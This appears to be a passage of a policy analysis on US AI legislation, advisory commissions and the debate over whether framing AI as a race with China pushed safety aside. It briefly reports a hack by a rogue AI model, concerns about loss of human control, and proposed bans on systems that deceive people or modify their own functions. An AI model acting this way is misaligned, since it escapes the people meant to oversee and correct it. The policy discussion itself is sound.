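Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own. Its members run large parts of the military, so they may hand the work to subordinates who can draft an acceptable report but cannot settle a dispute between the services. After January the committee has no set task until it closes on December 31, 2027. Basumallik and colleagues think continued attention from a few members of Congress could keep it useful. In March Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing on the department's plans for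 the committee and suggested topics related to AI competition with China.

### Adoption, security and safety

The other main AI provisions fall into three groups.

| Main aim | Section | What Congress ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption | 350 | Trials of AI for maintaining Army, Navy and Air Force ground vehicles |
| | 1534 | A task force to promote "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI |
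| | 218 | A more flexible way to test new software programs |
| Security | 1513 | Physical and computer security standards for AI, to be applied to contractors |
| | 6601 | NSA guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage |
| | 1532, 6604 | Bans on DeepSeek's AI in the Pentagon and in the intelligence agencies' national-security systems |
| Safety and oversight | 1533 | A common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models |
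| | 1061 | Notice to Congress when the Pentagon waives its rules on autonomous weapons |
| | 6602, 6603 | Performance tracking and testing standards for AI in the intelligence agencies |

Section 1533 comes closest to the new kind of testing the AI commission wanted. A team of Pentagon technology officials has until June 2027 to write an assessment method covering performance, testing, security and ethics. The department must then assess all its "major" AI systems by January 2028. Congress understandably set no minimum score, since a number written into law could soon be out of date.

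The definition of "major" is harder to defend. It covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes those still in research or testing. The most powerful systems may well have few users, at least at first. A targeting tool used by 60 analysts might not need an assessment, even though a program that helps 5,000 clerks file travel claims would.

In Section 1513, Congress required the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI development against the benefit of reducing risks to the department and the country. A few weeks after the act passed, in his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Hegseth ranked the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment". He called for treating such choices as if the country were at war, and created a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows AI down. Kraus therefore expects that officials may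 carry out the assessment provision with less attention to safety than its text suggests.

The act also authorizes $150 million in each of two years for Treasury Department rules on American investment in sensitive technologies, such as AI and chips, in China and other countries of concern. That is about nine times what the department requested in early 2024 to start such a program.

### What critics found lacking

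In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Amos Toh (2025), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, welcomed Congress finally regulating how intelligence agencies use AI, but called the new rules "threadbare" compared with the guidance issued under Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. That guidance identified specific dangers, such as unlawful discrimination, and safeguards such as independent reviews and protection for whistleblowers. The act requires agencies to track qualities such as "safety" and "fairness" but leaves them to work out how to measure these. Trump replaced the memorandum six months later, but the act's thinner rules remain in force because a president cannot repeal a law with a memorandum.

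Toh found other gaps. The security standards do not address the risk that someone could reconstruct personal data from a model trained on it. The act directs intelligence agencies to develop contract terms that would make them less dependent on a single supplier, but does not require them to use those terms. Congress also weakened controls on prices by raising the contract value at which a company must certify its cost data from $2 million to $10 million. It exempted "nontraditional" contractors, a group that includes many technology firms, entirely.

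The act gives Congress more information about autonomous weapons but does not limit what the Pentagon can do with them. When the department waives its senior reviews of a weapon, it must now notify the defense committees within 30 days, describe the weapon, and explain why it granted the waiver and how long it expects the waiver to last. Congress had already asked for notice of changes to the weapons directive in the fiscal 2024 act and for yearly reports on approved weapons in the fiscal 2025 act. There is still no cap on waivers, and the Pentagon does not have to tell Congress if one runs past its expected end.

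### The fiscal 2027 bill

The next defense bill could go further. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4, 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed a bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

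Both committees' versions address autonomous weapons. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy to include procedures for identifying which commander or operator is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack. Trump's June memorandum had already ordered an update within 90 days, but gave less detail about its contents. The Senate version is much more specific and would put the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting its own policy. The Senate version does not settle whether officials could still waive the reviews.

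Other provisions in the two versions cover reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, using AI agents "at scale and speed", and increasing competition among AI suppliers. Basumallik and colleagues also expected another attempt to override state AI laws, after legislators dropped such a provision from the previous bill shortly before it passed. Because the defense bill is almost certain to pass, legislators use it for measures that would loosen AI rules as well as measures that would tighten them.

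### The Atlantic Council's commission

In June 2026 a private commission convened by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, finished eight months of work on a plan for "sustained US leadership in AI". The table uses the members' affiliations in the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), and counts Siemens and the federal business of the consulting firm Accenture as technology companies.

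| | AI commission, 2018–2021 | Atlantic Council commission, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | Congress | A think tank |
| Members | 15 | 21, including two co-chairs |
| Technology companies | 6 | 14 |
| Universities and laboratories | 5 | None |
| Other members | 3 from defense and intelligence, 1 former communications regulator | 4 from the Atlantic Council, 1 lawyer, 1 consultant, 1 from the Mozilla Foundation |
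| Sitting members of Congress | None | 4 honorary co-chairs |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business had people on both commissions. The newer one also had members from Anthropic, Meta, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Two-thirds of its members came from technology companies, compared with two-fifths on the AI commission. It also had fewer academics, which matters as much because professors have less to gain from a particular policy on chips or procurement.

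The report only partly served the interests of the commission's company members. The commission wanted export controls that would not undermine American companies' business, which would suit Nvidia. But it also warned that selling advanced chips to adversaries could raise prices for American data centers, which does not help the case for sales to China.

The Atlantic Council commissioners treated safety mainly as a condition for leadership. They argued that Americans will not adopt AI they distrust, and that a serious failure could set the industry back by years. They cited a Stanford survey in which 38 percent of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with about 80 percent of people in China. The AI commission had used similar reasoning about soldiers and officials in 2021, and the Atlantic Council commissioners applied it to the whole public.

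Their proposals applied to private companies more directly than the AI commission's had. They proposed a federal framework with mandatory and voluntary standards, stricter treatment of riskier uses, transparency requirements and a system for reporting incidents. They also asked for money to develop better model evaluations, and for the United States to lead in writing international safety standards through NIST. They were less enthusiastic about AGI than the China commission. They did not see the present situation as a "narrow Manhattan Project" and wanted the use of existing AI across the economy to get as much attention as the next model.

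The commissioners described their recommendations as "directional rather than prescriptive". They did not say, for instance, which models a mandatory standard should cover, so a company could endorse the framework and later oppose any particular rule. The earlier AI commission, by contrast, had supplied draft laws. It still influenced the newer report, which calls the AI commission's target of $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research "a worthy goal".

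### Zoë Baird's commission on AI risk

In October 2026 Zoë Baird, who had advised Biden's commerce secretary on technology, called for a new bipartisan commission. The heads of the leading AI companies were warning of catastrophic risks and asking for regulation, while Congress and the president were far from agreement. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) argued that when an industry lobbies for its own regulation, the debate over whether to act should be over. The commission would work out what to do and issue its first report within six months. In the meantime, she wanted government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies.

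Her questions differ sharply from the ones Congress gave the AI commission in 2018.

| Subject | Congress's mandate, 2018 | Baird's questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | How to advance AI for national security and defense | What its role is, what it needs in order to evaluate AI risks, and what it can do in an emergency |
| Harm | Risks of military use; ethical concerns | Catastrophic risks, including loss of human control |
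| Private companies | No topic plainly covers a company losing control of its system | What developers and users of AI systems are responsible for, and how to enforce it |
| Information | Data standards | How companies, agencies and allies can share warnings before harm occurs |
| Other countries | Competitiveness and keeping a technological advantage | Which alliances are most urgent, and what to agree with China |

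Each commission's mandate favors certain conclusions before its members meet. Congress told the AI commission to find ways to advance AI, and the commission found many. Baird's commission would start from the view that government must oversee AI companies, so it would be unlikely to conclude that voluntary testing is enough. She still wants to maintain America's lead in AI development, but as one aim of the regulation, whereas competitiveness was the first topic on the 2018 list.

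Baird offers precedents from intelligence policy. After the Cold War, a congressional commission proposed redirecting the intelligence agencies toward threats such as terrorism. In 2002 the Markle Foundation, which she then headed, convened a task force on sharing intelligence. The task force finished its plan in about six months, and the plan later contributed to the work of the September 11 commission and then to law. She does not mention the AI commission, although it is the closest precedent in subject.

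The AI commission's history suggests that Baird's six-month deadline for an initial report is optimistic. Congress created that commission in August 2018, and it first met more than six months later, in March 2019. One advantage of Baird's plan is that the members would include congressional committee leaders. The Solarium commission, which had four sitting legislators, got much of its program into law quickly. Baird would also include AI developers, so the new commission would need the financial disclosures that the AI commission lacked.

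### A joint committee, a kill switch and a ban

*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes a different kind of body. A joint select committee is a temporary panel of senators and representatives, so no company executives would sit on it. The think tank, where Baird is a senior fellow, wants the committee to address automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If that loop ran quickly, models could improve faster than anyone could test them.

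The evidence for that danger is incomplete. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* found empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but reported that less is known about how much automation would speed up AI or what harm it might do. It still favored some preparation, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on data centers.

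House members had already proposed a more direct power in July, after a hack by a rogue OpenAI model. Their bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Neither Biden's 2023 order nor Trump's 2026 order on frontier models let officials block a release. A shutdown power would be most useful against a model that runs in its developer's data centers, and much less useful against one whose weights are already on thousands of private computers.

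Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the most restrictive bill. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had opened and issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

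The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. The ban addresses alignment more directly than anything in the AI commission's main proposals, but it could cover far more systems than its sponsors intend. Any chatbot that can bluff in a card game can deceive people in some sense, so regulators would need a narrower test.

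Sanders and Casar presented the bill on September 23, during a state visit by Xi Jinping. The day before, Trump had told reporters and diplomats at the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China by a lot. The sponsors' bill would instead require the new department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, also called for an agreement with Beijing on inspections and safety standards.

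### The opposition and the midterm elections

Casar says some of the bill's critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. If Chinese developers kept working, a pause could end the United States' lead without removing the danger. The objection is weaker against the rest of the bill, because a company can have its model tested without stopping work on the next one. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

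After the November elections, Daniel Castro made a broader case against restrictions in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026). He warned that an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans might combine development pauses with bans on new data centers, heavy taxes and sweeping regulation, which he thought would constrain American companies and limit the economic benefits of AI. His alternative includes more federal spending on safety research and support for the renamed testing center, CAISSI. People on both sides would therefore fund safety work, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to make companies stop development.

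The new select panels face resistance within Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee, but on December 1 Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader over him. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

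The elections made an AI law more likely, but its contents are still undecided. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and in an NBC exit poll a majority of voters called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends. Trump can veto whatever passes. If every member votes, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

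A safety measure would be harder to block with a veto if it were part of the defense bill. Congress overrode the president's veto of the fiscal 2021 act. The new Congress will start drafting its first defense bill in the spring of 2027, a few weeks after the steering committee's report on AGI is due.

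## The dispute over whether the race framing pushed safety aside

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman voiced similar views. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, and that the companies could regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Days earlier, President Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in the same newspaper.

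Since 2017, critics of the competition-first framing have argued that fear of a rival makes caution look like falling behind, and that companies seeking contracts and light regulation encourage this fear. In their view, this makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on dangers they share.

### How a race makes caution look costly

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, made an early version of the argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They wrote it in November 2017, nine months before Congress created the AI commission. They warned that a race to develop AI could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely, and that describing AI as a race carried risks too. They saw some basis for the description, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had just announced its goals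 for AI.

If officials think a Chinese company is three months behind, a two-month safety test uses up two-thirds of the American lead. Whoever proposed the test then has to explain why the delay isn't reckless, even though the model would be just as dangerous if no rival were close.

Some people in the national-security community agreed with the critics. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), published a month after the AI commission first met, argued that the arms-race narrative reflected a mistaken view of the risks from AI and created new risks. In its view, falling behind was not the real danger for any country.

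Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, applied the argument to military AI. They began with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed some of the first methods for deciding how much risk from a technology is acceptable. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West argued that AI developers now use a supposed arms race to avoid such limits. They blamed AI safety organizations as well as companies, because they thought both had replaced established engineering tests with vaguer ones.

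Starr's example also counts against the simplest version of the critics' case, that a race forces a country to give up safety standards, because he proposed a numerical limit during the arms race with the Soviet Union. The comparison is imperfect because his limit was for civilian power plants, while the pressure to move fast was greatest for weapons.

### Who uses the argument

AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) collected cases in which companies had used China as an argument against rules that had little to do with defense. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a reply to the suggestion of breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that House antitrust bills would harm national security. Twelve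 former senior defense officials then made similar points in a letter, and *Politico* found that all of them had ties to organizations that big technology companies funded or were linked to.

The lobbyists' description of China was partly wrong, because China had been passing its own data-protection rules and had taken action against Alibaba and Tencent over competition. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce similarly argued that a federal privacy bill could hold American companies back in a global race with China.

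The AI Now Institute also reported evidence against its own case. In a July 2021 order on competition, President Biden said the answer to foreign monopolies "is not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". An official could therefore accept that China was a serious rival and still want to regulate American companies.

The companies made the China argument at greater length in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. That change would have saved OpenAI money regardless of Chinese competition. Google used milder language, describing a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy.

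The submissions show what companies thought would persuade the government, but they probably don't show what changed its mind, because Trump had made AI dominance official policy in January, two months before the companies wrote.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines how the argument spreads in Congress through a thematic analysis of recurring ideas in the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values and to the country's lead over its rivals, and several senators then made the same connection. One speaker told the senators to be "very careful" to balance security and misuse concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead".

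A thematic analysis cannot show whether the witnesses changed any senator's mind. Senator Chuck Schumer had been warning about a technology race since 2019, so he did not get the idea from these hearings. Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they describe the same testing bill to two random groups of congressional aides, warn only one group about China, and compare how many in each support it.

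### California's bill and the fight over state laws

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

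The legislature passed SB 1047 anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. Responsible Statecraft reports that the industry's side also widely used ordinary economic arguments about innovation, and that the national-security argument seems especially potent in Washington. The bill is therefore weak support for the critics, because the China argument did not persuade the legislators it was aimed at and was not Newsom's main objection.

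The industry then asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads about the race with China, and the group's chief executive said that a "patchwork" of state laws would let China surge ahead. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws as part of a budget bill. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would lose the AI race without it.

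The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. The count exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading Senate supporter, voted to remove it. Cruz was still arguing in September that beating China had to come before regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Legislators dropped a similar measure from the defense bill that December. So the race argument failed twice in one year in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump turned to an executive order to discourage state laws.

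The argument against a patchwork of state laws does not depend on competition with China. A company with thirty employees that has to follow fifteen different state laws will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on engineers, even if it has no foreign competitors. In this dispute, competition with China seems to have been an extra argument for a policy that companies already wanted.

### The order Trump postponed

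The critics have a better case with the executive order that Trump planned to sign on May 21, 2026. It was a stricter draft of his June order on voluntary reviews of frontier models. According to Lawfare, the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he didn't like parts of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

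Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spoke with the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). An official quoted by Lawfare said that Sacks had called without telling anyone and "derailed" the order. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version with a shorter review.

Here a president weakened a safety measure and gave competition with China as his reason, as the critics would predict. His own statement is much better evidence of that motive than the anonymous website that reported it. But it doesn't show that the China argument was decisive. Trump had heard from three people with large interests in the AI industry, and he might have dropped the draft for any reason they gave him, though the rivalry at least gave him one that was easier to defend in public than a call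 from a friend.

### Whether giving up regulation would pay

Abiri, a law professor in China, accepts for the sake of argument that nations are competing and asks whether deregulation would help one of them win. He calls the idea that deregulation would help the "Regulation Sacrifice". The sacrifice makes sense only if a technical lead lasts, regulation slows companies down substantially, and the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away.

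On the first point, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Later events fit his view, at least for models. Zhipu, for example, needed only about five months to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The American lead in chips has lasted longer. A supporter of deregulation could also reply that if a lead lasts only five months, each month of delay matters more.

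His evidence on how regulation affects competitiveness is weaker, because much of the research concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, and he notes that car makers such as Tesla and BYD prospered under strict standards. But a carmaker can sell a design for years, while a leading AI model may be out of date in six months, so a rule that delays a model by 90 days differs greatly from one that adds two percent to the price of a car. The effect of AI rules probably depends a great deal on whether companies have to wait for approval or can keep working while they run the tests.

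Abiri's argument about security is more convincing. If an American company releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, a hostile group can use it without developing its own. Beating China to that model would not protect Americans from it. Even someone who cares only about the rivalry therefore has reason to want some safety rules. But Abiri goes too far in calling all three assumptions false. He has good reasons to doubt the first and third, but the second remains largely untested for AI.

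### The case for the race framing

People who describe AI as a race are right that the rivalry exists. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a technology with many uses and not a weapon, but accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI. The AI commission wrote mainly about military and intelligence uses, so its race language was more defensible than the same language in an advertisement about state consumer laws.

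Defenders also argue that a country in the lead can set the safety standards that others follow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". A Brazilian hospital choosing between American and Chinese models, for example, may end up relying on the safety tests of whichever country supplies the better model. The argument depends on the leading country having standards worth spreading, and by September 2026 the United States had a voluntary testing framework that it had not published.

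Nuclear history suggests that a large lead can also hinder agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control. One study in Hatz's review concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

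A different defense is that moving faster could make the world safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argued that much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how close their rivals are and may miscalculate. A shorter period would leave less time for such mistakes. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warned that rapid development was already leading developers to cut corners. Kreps has a point about mistakes between governments, but her argument does not address Brundage's worry, because knowing how far ahead China is would not make an untested system work properly.

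Both sides can find support in formal models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two rival states that can deploy a new technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or if one is far behind, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the trailing state deploys it despite the risk. Supporters of export controls can cite the first result, since a large lead discourages the trailing state from taking that risk. But in the second situation the shared danger falls if the trailing state catches up, so a narrow lead over a bitter rival may be worse than no lead. A lead of a few months over China looks more like the second situation.

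Competition may also encourage safety directly. The AI commission and the Biden administration both thought that people would adopt AI more readily if they had reason to trust it. The same pressure may now be reaching China. In a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argued that it was becoming harder for the Chinese AI industry to treat safety as a minor issue.

### Cooperation with China

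Ó hÉigeartaigh has since written that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this and adds that China may come to feel it has to race if the story becomes widely believed. The paper notes that the United States and China have not yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, which suggests there is still time to avoid a similar race.

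Transformer reports a small example of the damage done by the race framing. While experts were meeting at an AI conference in Shanghai, the White House released the AI Action Plan, whose first line says the country is in a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but the problem is plausible, because someone who asks Beijing to slow down needs to be able to say that Washington might do the same.

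Talk of a race evidently does not prevent every kind of cooperation. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Xi and Trump, the president who talks most about winning, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

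The channel is a modest step, because it helps after something has gone wrong and does not limit what either country builds. Hatz describes research on nuclear safety cooperation that may explain why the two governments started with it. Rivals can share simple safety measures fairly easily, but complex ones require technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risks exposing its secrets. An American official can warn Beijing about a rogue AI agent in a phone call. Joint testing of each other's best models would be much harder to arrange, and years of hostile language are most likely to damage that kind of cooperation.

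### Other explanations

Industry lobbying is the hardest rival explanation to separate from the race framing, because lobbyists use the framing. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos about the Chinese threat. A political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

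The dispute over chip exports shows that the race framing can support opposing policies. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should be under export controls but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Both wanted the United States to win, and each favored a policy that suited their own company. The framing therefore cannot have decided the outcome, but it can still affect which proposals are considered, since a measure that only prevents accidents at home has no obvious place in a debate about beating China.

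Party control explains the revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 better than the race framing does, since Republicans had promised it before the election, but it explains less of what followed. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* that many of Trump's own supporters favor AI regulation. Republicans and their industry allies fought among themselves over the May order, and nearly every Republican senator voted against the moratorium on state laws.

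The race framing was well established in Washington by 2021, when the federal government had almost no safety policy for private companies' models. Most such policy came after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, under officials who accepted the race framing. If the framing simply pushed safety aside, safety policy should not have grown so quickly in 2023. Critics of the framing can reply that safety policy would have grown even more without it, which is possible but hard to test. ChatGPT also made AI companies far more valuable, which gave them more reason to fight regulation and more money to do so.

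China's own conduct matters as well, since its 2017 plan and its surveillance of minorities were real. According to Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people in China had used its models for influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. Rosen connects the operations to the dispute over data centers. They give officials a real reason to be wary, but OpenAI also gains if the public associates opposition to data centers with Beijing. People who live near a planned data center can object for their own reasons, such as its effect on their electricity bills.

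### Whether the commission created the framing

The race framing was spreading before the AI commission existed. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote in 2018 that a Google search for "AI arms race" would have returned fewer than 300 results before 2016, but by then returned more than 50,000. Search counts are a crude measure, but the increase is too large to dismiss easily. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

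The commission gave the race framing official standing. AI Now Institute describes a change from "a sporadic talking point" to "an increasingly institutionalized position", and uses the commission and SCSP as its main examples. A company executive who says the country is losing to China wants something from the government, but when fifteen commissioners say it unanimously in a report that Congress requested, a legislator can cite them without seeming to do a company a favor. The commission also supplied draft laws and a budget target that senators were still using three years later.

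The people who used the commission's argument were less receptive to some of its warnings. The commission had warned that the concentration of AI in a few large companies threatened American competitiveness. The AI Now Institute complained that later proposals would leave researchers renting computing from those same companies, though the commission itself had suggested renting. SCSP later favored "non-regulatory approaches to governance" but, according to the AI Now Institute, did not clearly define them.
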